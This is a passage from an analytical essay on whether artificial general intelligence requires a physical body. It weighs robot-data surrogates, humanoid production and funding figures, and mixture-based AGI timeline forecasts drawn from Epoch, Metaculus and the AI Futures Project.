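Levine argues that surrogates for robot data, such as simulation and human video, become worse replacements as models improve. Someone has to decide how a surrogate corresponds to the real robot, for example by treating the gap between finger and thumb as a gripper, and the surrogate is useful only where that correspondence holds. A more capable model can detect more of the differences between film and robot, or between simulator and kitchen. It can then learn separate behaviour for each, so less of what it learns from the surrogate carries over to the real robot. Developers could hide the differences, perhaps by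 painting a robot arm over the human one, but Levine thinks this also removes information the model needs to generalise.

Levine's company has invested heavily in real robot data, so he has a stake in the conclusion. His argument is still serious, and the eight-number hand is a good example of the human design choices he distrusts.

The best evidence against Levine's argument is a paper he co-authored with Kareer and colleagues. In it, film of people became more useful as the models trained on more varied robot data, when it should have become less useful if better models separated humans from robots more sharply. The models' internal representations of people and robots also moved closer together. On two of three tasks, film of people was nearly as good as recordings from the robot itself, but on the third, clearing a table, the robot's own recordings were far better (65% against 25%).

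A reader of Levine's essay used the example of tennis to point out that a player can learn most of the game through drills, which are a surrogate for matches, and then finish by playing strong opponents. The important question is how much match play the player needs. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* adds that it may be impossible to collect enough real data, estimating that recording 100 trillion robot movements would take years even if everyone on Earth took part. That is a good argument for surrogates only if robots need anything like 100 trillion movements. The successes with an hour of robot data per task suggest that they may not need that many.

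Levine seems right that skilled handling will still require some real data. Even Skild, according to NVIDIA, trains on recordings from real robots as well as on simulation and video of people. But his argument is consistent with needing either a few hours of data per task or 100,000 years of it, and those amounts imply very different dates.

### What the substitutes would do to the delay

Substitutes have to supply nearly all the experience a machine needs before they shorten the wait much. If they supply a share s, robots have to record only the remaining R · (1 − s). The invented fleet of 10,000 robots, doubling every year, would need 4.8 years to record Goldberg's 100,000 robot-years. If substitutes supplied 99%, as the simulator did for grasping, the fleet would need about four months. If they supplied half, it would still need 3.9 years, because a growing fleet records most of its data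 near the end. If a machine mainly needs to learn about touch and force, no substitute yet supplies a large enough share.

| Substitute | Delay under the strong thesis | Delay under the weak thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulators | Shorter, if they reduce the practice a real body needs, but not zero unless that practice finishes in time | Could be zero, if the simulated worlds are varied enough |
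| Learned simulators | The same, with more variety but less reliable physics | Could be zero, if the generated worlds stay consistent |
| Human film | Could be near zero on the lenient reading, which accepts other people's bodies; on the strict reading, film is only preparation | Little direct effect, because the learner doesn't act, but film can help build learned simulators |
| Language and vision models | Shorter, because a robot doesn't have to learn names and instructions from experience | Shorter, for the same reason, but reading isn't interaction |

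The sim-to-real gap matters much less under the weak thesis, which requires a consistent world rather than an accurate copy of ours. A simulator with the wrong friction is still consistent. Skild's 140 years of simulated football would therefore count as interaction even if the robot fell over on a real pitch, although a football game offers very little variety. Learned simulators can show almost any scene but may not follow the same rules from one minute to the next. If developers fix that before the rest of AGI is ready, the weak thesis implies no delay, even if robots still can't do physical tasks such as plugging in a cable.

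## How fast robots and investment can scale

Robots will have to learn through physical practice whatever they can't learn from simulators and video. The earlier estimate that a fleet could record 100,000 robot-years in about five years assumed that a fleet of 10,000 robots would double every year. That growth depends on factory capacity, investment, and demand for the robots.

### What factories could produce

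In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Extending that trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, partly because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Also, most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many a warehouse or a household would buy. Denain and Rivière consider four-legged robots, which customers use for inspection and security, a better guide. Output of those reached about 81,000 in 2025 and doubles every ten months.

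They then asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The closest precedents are wars, which create urgent demand for complicated goods. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the urgent demand began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
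| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases most like robotics, the multiple by which output grew each year rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière applied this increase to a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

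Limits on factories and parts make the lower end more likely. With unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a US car plant can retool in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Construction would therefore take up much of 2028.

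The tightest limit is precision gears. A motor spins fast but weakly, so each major joint needs a compact gearbox, called a reducer, that trades speed for turning force. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, a type found in joints that bear weight, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

A second type of reducer gives the same limit. The true limit is lower because other industries need these gears too, and dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. So the good hands that Brooks is waiting for would also be harder to mass-produce. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030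 even without a surge in demand.

They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if gear production expands aggressively, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. These figures assume that robots become very useful by the end of 2027. Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects that shipments will pass 510,000 a year by 2030.

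### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), got a far higher number from the weight of the world's cars. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts with 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If car factories switched to robots and produced half as much by weight, they would make

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

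He rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that number might take less than five years once robots can do many physical jobs. He expects costs to fall by about 20% each time output doubles, so a thousandfold increase in output would cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000.

Todd treats a kilogram of robot as equivalent to a kilogram of car, while Epoch counts the parts. Building a billion humanoids a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take 6 billion reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. Denain and Rivière consider at most a thirtyfold increase plausible by 2030. Todd admits that a scarce part might hold up production, and asks readers who know about manufacturing whether his plan is feasible. He calculates that if factories can't convert, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling.

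Some of the gap between Epoch's and Todd's estimates comes from the dates they chose. If output reached 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and kept growing about 5.5-fold a year, the fastest rate in Epoch's scenario, it would pass a billion a year in less than three more years. That would be within six years of the surge in demand, close to Todd's five, but wartime growth would have to last twice as long as Epoch assumes.

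Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. Denain and Rivière instead assume human managers and workers, which fits the strong thesis better because no AGI would exist yet to run the factories.

The implied delay depends much less on which estimate is right than on when people start to want a million robots. On either estimate, the world could have that many within a few years of people wanting them. If the robots recorded usable data a quarter of the time, they would log Goldberg's 100,000 robot-years in about five months.

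### Shipments and funding in 2026

So far, output has kept growing almost as fast as the trend that Denain and Rivière distrust. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, up from 16,000 in 2025, which is a doubling time of about seven months.

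Other firms' counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots (Gasgoo's *IDC*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Most of the robots come from two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree. Figure and Tesla, the American companies that attract the most attention, each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

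Money is plentiful for now. Lichtenberg reports that venture capitalists had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups by the end of November, more than double the record set in all of 2025. At $100,000 each, $12 billion would buy 120,000 humanoids, over twice as many as the industry is likely to ship this year. It would also cover the lower estimate of the wages for recording 100,000 robot-years, roughly $9 billion. Unitree raised another $905 million when it listed in Shanghai in August, and its shares rose 460% on the first day.

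### What the new robots do

Few of these robots do work that would teach a general-purpose model much. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, performance, data production and research. Another 19% served or guided the public, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses, which together received about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) instead puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments. The two estimates may partly differ in how they classify robots, since one hired to perform at a shop opening is arguably in commercial use.

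Like dancing robots, robots in data-collection centres do no useful work, but they produce valuable recordings. A dancing robot records almost nothing about handling objects. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributes 22% of the money spent on humanoids in 2025 to data production and 26% to entertainment.

The accounts of Agility Robotics, an American company, show how little paid work humanoid robots have done. Its robot, Digit, mainly carries plastic storage boxes in warehouses and factories. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that the company had revenue of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, figures it had to publish before joining the stock market in November. Digits had logged more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, or about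 7.4 robot-years, which is a third of what Ambi's parcel sorters recorded.

Agility's revenue was only $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). At the company's standard rent of about $8,500 a month, three or four robots would earn that much over six months, though early customers may pay less. It is also unclear how many robots are at work. Agility lists eight at the parts maker Schaeffler, but Schaeffler reports three.

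Three more Digits work for GXO, a logistics company. At its warehouse in Georgia, Digits moved 100,000 boxes in about 17 months, or 196 a day. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) estimates that one person could match that daily total in a single shift. GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple of years for one. But GXO has ordered Digits for two more warehouses, which suggests it expects them to improve.

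Agility plans to have about 7,000 of its newest robots at work by 2030. If each worked 20 hours a day, together they would log about 5,800 robot-years annually and reach Yao's 100 million hours in two years. But the robots might spend most of those hours carrying boxes.

### Why few robots do varied work

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a second Epoch study, Rivière and Denain (2026) explain why customers don't give robots more varied jobs. They looked for the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks and graded how close it was to everyday use.

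| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking and placing varied items, underwater inspection |
| In pilot schemes | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
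| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots had reached regular use in only one of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects. They were three to ten times slower than people at many tasks, but Rivière and Denain think the main problem is transferring skills to new objects and places. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task it has practised, with the same objects and in the same place. For example, a robot from Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, probably because it had learned that particular lock.

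A robot can do paid work without being able to apply its skills to many new situations. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and folded 99% of them well enough. Towels are much alike, so the same robots might not be able to fold a family's laundry. Physical Intelligence's robots have handled more variety. They folded unfamiliar clothes and tidied bedrooms in homes they had never seen, though they often needed more than one try.

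Robots have improved since February. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a robot using the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. An earlier model had never managed either task. The robot also took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29%. These were laboratory tests, and the scores alone don't show whether the robot could close a different toolbox.

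The company also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get a set of ten right only about two-thirds of the time. Rivière and Denain required more than 99% reliability for picking and placing items in regular commercial use.

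Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably, and that it lost little performance when moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This is good evidence of transfer from one place to another, but the task stayed the same. Companies could still gather varied data if they can train a robot for each new job in a few weeks.

### Whether machines, money or usefulness sets the pace

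How fast robots scale currently depends on how useful they are. Factories make only about a tenth of the humanoids that today's gear supply would allow, and investors are offering more money than ever. But few customers want robots for varied work, because robots can't yet do it reliably. Better transfer would bring in more customers and, with them, more varied recordings, which would shorten the implied delay.

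More money shortens the delay if companies spend it on varied recordings, but spending it on more entertainment robots would do little. If money also sped up the rest of AI by the same amount, AGI would arrive sooner but the delay from needing a body would stay the same.

A shortage of machines doesn't lengthen the delay yet. It could once robots become useful, but under the strong thesis it would probably add only a year or two. New factories take about that long to build, and a million robots would be enough even for Goldberg's figure. A shortage would matter more if AGI were defined to include nearly all physical work at the cost of human labor, because robots become cheap only when factories mass-produce them. By Todd's rule, making 3 million humanoids a year would cut the cost of each to about $16,000.

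### If investment fell

The recordings that companies pay for would decline first, because they stop when the wages stop. Robots doing paid work would keep recording if customers' fees covered their upkeep, but there are few such robots. Agility used about $100 million in cash in 2025. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market deal brought in about $465 million. At the 2025 rate, that would last less than five years. Agility had hoped for more than $620 million, but many shareholders in the company it merged with took their money back.

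Unitree is safer, since it made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). But its best-selling humanoid goes mostly to researchers and teachers, whose budgets might shrink in a crash too.

The delay from a crash would depend on how much data AGI needs. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots doubles every year for two years, then stops growing because the money runs out. It would have 40,000 robots and almost 11,000 robot-years of recordings. Yao's 100 million hours would be only weeks away, so the crash would cause almost no delay. Reaching Goldberg's 100,000 robot-years would take nearly 11 years in total, instead of 4.8 if the doubling had continued. If companies also had to switch off half the robots, it would take almost 20.

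A crash across the whole AI industry would slow both robot learning and the other work on AGI. If it set each back three years, AGI would come three years later, but needing a body would add no more delay than before. It would add more if robotics were set back further than the other work. That seems likely, because chatbots already have many paying customers, while the robot maker Agility's operating loss in 2025 was nearly 80 times its sales.

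## How forecasts can give weight to the claim

Nobody knows whether AGI needs a body, so a forecaster has to allow for several possibilities at once. She can estimate the chance of AGI by a given year as if each possibility were true, then average the results, with more weight on the possibilities she finds more credible. This is a mixture forecast:

P(AGI by year T) = w₁ · P₁(T) + w₂ · P₂(T) + w₃ · P₃(T)

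Each w is her credence in one possibility, and each P(T) is the chance of AGI by year T if that possibility is true. The credences must add up to 100%, so the possibilities can't overlap. The strong and weak theses overlap as people usually state them, because a machine that learns through a physical body also learns by interaction. So in the mixture, the weak thesis must mean that interaction is necessary but a simulated or digital world is enough.

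The table works through an example for 2035. All its numbers are invented.

| | Chance of AGI by 2035 if true | Weights of someone who doubts that a body is needed | Weights of someone who leans towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a body nor interaction is needed | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Interaction is needed, but not a body | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| A physical body is needed | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall chance of AGI by 2035** | | **52.5%** | **34.5%** |

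The first total is 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 15. The two people agree about how fast robots and software will improve, but their forecasts differ by 18 points. Moving ten points of credence from the top row to the bottom row lowers the forecast by 4.5 points.

If everything else AGI needs has a 60% chance of being ready by 2035, the 15% implies a one-in-four chance that bodily experience will be ready if the rest is. Someone who thinks pooled recordings are enough (the lenient reading) might find that too low, since even a fleet stuck at 10,000 robots could record Yao's 100 million hours in under five years. Someone who thinks each machine needs decades of its own experience (the strict reading) would put the chance near zero. A forecaster who can't decide between the two readings can split the bottom row. For example, a 4% weight on the lenient reading with a 30% chance and a 6% weight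 on the strict reading with a 5% chance together contribute the same 1.5 points as before.

The definitional thesis has no row, because it is a choice about what to forecast. If the chosen definition includes physical work, all three chances fall.

### Why a small weight mostly affects the late dates

A 10% credence in the strong thesis barely changes the median date, but it makes very late dates much more likely. The next table extends the invented example to other years. The fourth column leaves out the strong thesis and keeps the other two weights in the same proportion.

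| By | No body or interaction needed | Interaction needed | Body needed | Mixture without the strong thesis | Mixture with 10% on the strong thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 15% | 3% | 26.7% | 24.3% |
| 2035 | 60% | 45% | 15% | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| 2040 | 78% | 65% | 25% | 75.1% | 70.1% |
| 2050 | 93% | 85% | 45% | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 2060 | 98% | 94% | 60% | 97.1% | 93.4% |

If the chances rise steadily between rows, adding the strong thesis delays the median by only about eight months, but it delays the date when AGI becomes 90% likely by almost six years, from 2049 to 2055. The chance that AGI comes after 2060 more than doubles, from 2.9% to 6.6%, and the strong thesis accounts for 4 of those 6.6 points.

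The median moves little because the other two possibilities are adding about six percentage points a year at that stage, which soon makes up the loss. By 2050 they have few points left to add. In the extreme case, if the strong thesis ruled out AGI before 2060, someone who gave the thesis even slightly more than a 10% chance could not be 90% confident of AGI by then, however sure they were of everything else.

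A large weight on the strong thesis does move the median. With 50% on that thesis, 20% on the weak one and 30% on neither, the median falls just after 2040, about six years later than with a weight of 10%.

### A chain of ten probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a different method, multiplying the chances of ten steps to reach their estimate of 0.4%. They wrote the paper in 2023 for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest used the strict economic definition of AGI, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set that cost at $25 an hour, including the robot where a task needs one.

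| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% |
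| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The paper invites readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that step to 100%, which raises the forecast to about 0.7%. Setting the learning step to 100% as well raises it to about 1.7%. These two steps cut the forecast by a factor of about four, and the other eight by a factor of sixty. Most of the reduction comes from computing costs, factories and politics.

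The two steps also correspond to different theses. The robot step belongs to the definitional thesis, because robots are in the chain only to meet the contest's definition, which includes physical work. The learning step is closer to the strong thesis. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask readers to imagine a child who grows up strapped to a chair, seeing, hearing and tasting but never acting, and is then expected to stand up and go off to college. But the learning step also covers chemists and lawyers who learn from years of feedback at work, and someone could worry about that kind of learning without thinking a body is needed.

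The estimate for robots starts from cost. If a robot lasts 20,000 working hours and can take up $10 of the $25, it can cost $200,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then suppose that AGIs do a tenth of the world's work and need robots for four-fifths of those hours, or 800 billion hours a year:

800 billion / 20,000 = 40 million new robots a year

This forecast is now old, and humanoids have since become cheaper and better at walking. In 2023 the best one might have cost about $200,000, and the paper used the poor walking of robots controlled by neural networks as evidence that the algorithms were missing. Manufacturers would have to double output every 21 months, a third of the current pace, to go from about 54,000 humanoids this year to 40 million a year by 2043. Lowering the price and making enough robots therefore look easier than they did, though capable hands remain a problem.

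The paper also uses its method to estimate a 41% chance of AGI by 2100. That date leaves time for slow learning, so the paper drops that step, and it raises the chance of good enough robots to 90%. Removing the robot step would raise the total only to about 45%. On these numbers, the need for robots affects the chance of AGI by 2043 much more than the chance by 2100.

### Whether the chain understates the odds

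Multiplying ten numbers below 100% almost always gives a small result, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge under the heading "Is our framework a trick?" They say this method can mislead if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome, or if it uses probabilities that don't take into account that the earlier steps succeeded, as Nate Silver's did for Trump. They think they avoided both errors, because their steps don't assume any particular algorithm and they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's does. They also assumed that such a world would face more danger from war and regulation. They offer their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the method can produce a high number.

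In a public exchange with the authors, one critic objected that the chain requires success at every step, even though success at one step can make up for failure at another. Suppose a result depends on the sum of five independent scores, each equally likely to be above or below average. The sum has an even chance of being above average, but someone who requires all five to be above average will put the chance at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Similarly, how good robot bodies need to be depends on the AI. The critic thought an AI well beyond human level could manage with existing bodies, whereas a weak one would need bodies better than ours.

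The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that some of their estimates would have been far lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. They doubted that existing robots could do most human jobs, even if a human-level AGI controlled them. The critic agreed that an AGI at that level would need cheap, human-like bodies. One author was open to raising the 40% estimate for fast learning.

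The reply addresses the charge that the paper ignored links between the steps, but not the objection about trade-offs. Suppose a robot can do a job if it has either an excellent controller or an excellent hand, and each has an independent 50% chance of existing by 2043. The chance that the robot can do the job by then is 75%. Treating both as required steps and multiplying their probabilities gives 25%. More careful conditional probabilities wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is in requiring both. For closely linked steps, the paper recommends keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. That helps when two steps succeed or fail together, but not when one can replace the other.

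Both sides said they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. The paper called a large speed-up before AGI unlikely, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips had each helped to produce more of themselves without causing an explosion of growth. The evidence has since moved towards the critic's view. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has already raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. They base this on estimates by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

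A chain can still be used as part of a mixture. Including the robot and learning steps gives the forecast for someone certain that both are necessary. Setting both steps to 100% gives the forecast for someone certain that neither is. Someone undecided between these positions can average the two totals, which gives about 1%.

### Metaculus's two questions

The two questions on Metaculus seem to offer a direct measurement, because the stricter one includes the model car. In late October 2026 the forecasts were:

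| Question | Median | Range shown with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Like the gap a year earlier, this one of three years and two months can't be attributed to embodiment alone, because the stricter question adds other requirements too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the criteria, includes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the system and can send it images and audio as well as text. The system also has to answer expert questions across many fields. If those requirements take until November 2030 to meet and a robot can build the car by 2029, the car adds no delay.

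The delay from needing a body could be longer than the gap between the two questions' forecast dates, because the weaker question has obstacles of its own. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because a single system had to meet every criterion, including one that involves the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. When that market opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2025. The date may have moved later partly because developers had little reason to enter one system for such an odd set of tests. If a system could meet all the stricter question's mental requirements by early 2027 but couldn't meet the car requirement until late 2030, the delay would be more than three years.

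The gap has also narrowed quickly, from five years and eight months in October 2025. Nearly all of the change came from the stricter question, since the median for the weaker one moved by only about six weeks. Forecasters may have become more hopeful about robots, the long Turing test or AI in general. Metaculus's list of the factors most likely to move the stricter date includes long chains of agent actions, funding, electricity supplies and a war over Taiwan, but not robots. That is weak evidence that forecasters don't see the model car as the main obstacle.

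A better test would ask the stricter question twice, with and without the car. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much forecasters think this one physical task delays AGI. It still wouldn't measure the strong thesis, that a machine must learn through a body before it can reason like a person. Someone who believes that would give a late date for both versions, and the two dates might be the same.

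### Forecasts that leave physical work out

Many forecasts exclude physical work by definition. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, has three main milestones. AI reaches the first, the Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, applies a similar test to a company's research staff. The third, the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In its charts, the group defines AGI as the third milestone.

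In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much. Both milestones could be reached without robots.

The inputs don't involve robots either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) combines three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on the length of programming tasks AI can do, one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and one on AI companies' revenue. In the simplest version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the *extra* speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up.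 The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

This was also a mixture forecast, since each author weighted the three methods and the model combined the results. The weights made little difference because all three methods gave similar dates. Weights matter much more for embodiment, because the theses can imply dates decades apart.

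The strong thesis still matters for these forecasts, because it applies to cognitive work too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance of such an AI before 2028 if no body is needed. She also gives the strong thesis a 10% chance of being true and thinks bodily experience can't be ready by then. Her overall forecast should be 90% of 65%, or 58.5%.

One of the group's adjustments suggests how to add the thesis to a simulation. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different assumptions. Brendan Halstead worried that the model might omit steps that have to happen one after another, so in 25% of his runs he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and the AI that matches top experts. A forecaster who gives the strong thesis 10% could do something similar:

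1. In each run, draw a date for everything else AGI needs.
2. In 10% of runs, also draw a date for enough bodily experience, and make it earlier where AI progress has been faster.
3. In those runs, use the later of the two dates as the date of AGI.
4. Count the share of all runs in which AGI arrives by 2035.

The second step accounts for the links between robotics and the rest of AI, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess a figure like 15% directly.

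Shorter forecasts for the rest of AI can make the implied delay longer. If bodily experience is ready in 2037, moving the date for everything else from 2032 to 2028 lengthens the delay from five years to nine, although AGI still arrives in 2037. Superhuman AI researchers might then shorten the wait by finding better ways to train robots. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts that became shorter in November, including one from Dwarkesh Patel, Levine's interviewer, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also includes a section on the many sceptics.

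The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a milestone that also excludes physical work. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every "primarily non-physical" occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

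The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date for agreement was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of agreement by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it reaches 50% in about 2057. These dates are for the panel's agreement, which could come some time after the system exists.

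So this panel's date for AGI without physical work is about twenty years later than Metaculus's date for AGI that can assemble a model car. Subtracting one from the other would imply that requiring a body makes AGI arrive about twenty years sooner. The two groups have different members, definitions and expectations about AI, and those differences can easily outweigh the effect of requiring a body. To estimate that effect, a forecaster has to compare answers from the same people at the same time.

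### Counting the same doubt twice

A published forecast may already allow for the chance that AGI needs a body. Some people who answer Metaculus's questions or the institute's survey presumably think it does and gave later dates because of it. Anyone who treats their combined forecast as if it assumed AGI doesn't need a body, and then adds weight for the strong thesis, counts that chance twice. In the earlier example, 52.5% already included a 10% weight on the strong thesis. Mixing it again with a 10% chance that the answer is 15% gives 48.75%, which is nearly four points too low.

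If the forecaster knows the weight already included, she can remove it:

(52.5 − 0.1 × 15) / 0.9 ≈ 56.7%

This is the chance without the strong thesis, and she can now give the thesis whatever weight she prefers. In practice, she rarely knows how much weight a crowd has given it.

General allowances for unknown factors cause a similar problem. The AI Futures Project explains that in August, Eli Lifland made his forecast longer than the model's output, partly because the model might be missing important limits and partly because developers might run short of good data. A shortage of physical experience would be one such limit. Anyone who adds a further delay for robot data to his adjusted forecast should first consider how much of that delay the adjustment already covers.

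In a chain of probabilities, one piece of evidence can lower the estimates for several steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the slow progress of self-driving cars to argue that the basic algorithms were still missing. One of them later used it again, in an exchange with the critic, to argue that learning from the real world would be slow even with good algorithms. The critic pointed out that the missing algorithms might already explain the slow progress. If so, the cars' record is weak evidence about how quickly a machine with good algorithms would learn.

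Forecasters can make a similar mistake with mixtures by counting the same evidence twice. Clumsy robots are a reason to think that bodily experience will arrive late, so they should lower the chance of AGI by 2035 *if* a body is needed. They are not by themselves a reason to think that a body is needed. For example, a forecaster might respond to a failed laundry demonstration by cutting that chance from 15% to 10% and also raising her credence in the strong thesis from 10% to 20%. To justify the second change, she would need evidence that machines without bodies fail at something *because* they lack one.

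## What observations would support or refute the claim

Most failures have several possible causes, so it is hard to show that a machine fails at something because it lacks a body. Saying what each thesis rules out is easier.

A system that did the full range of remote work without any bodily training would refute the strong thesis. On the lenient reading, bodily training includes robot recordings and film from wearable cameras, so the system must have learned from neither. The web contains plenty of film from head-mounted cameras, and a supporter could say that any model trained on it had learned from a body. For a clean test, developers would have to leave such film out, and they have little commercial reason to. A supporter could even count text as bodily training, because people with bodies wrote it. The thesis would then rule out almost nothing that anyone is likely to build and would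 give no reason to expect a delay.

A system that could do all remote work after training only on passive data, such as text or film, would refute the weak thesis. Ma and Narayanan make a similar prediction, that a program that manipulates symbols without ever acting can predict patterns but can't generalise beyond its training. Today's leading models don't provide a test because their training includes writing programs and running them. A test would need a model trained only to predict, and companies rarely stop at that stage when training through practice makes a better product.

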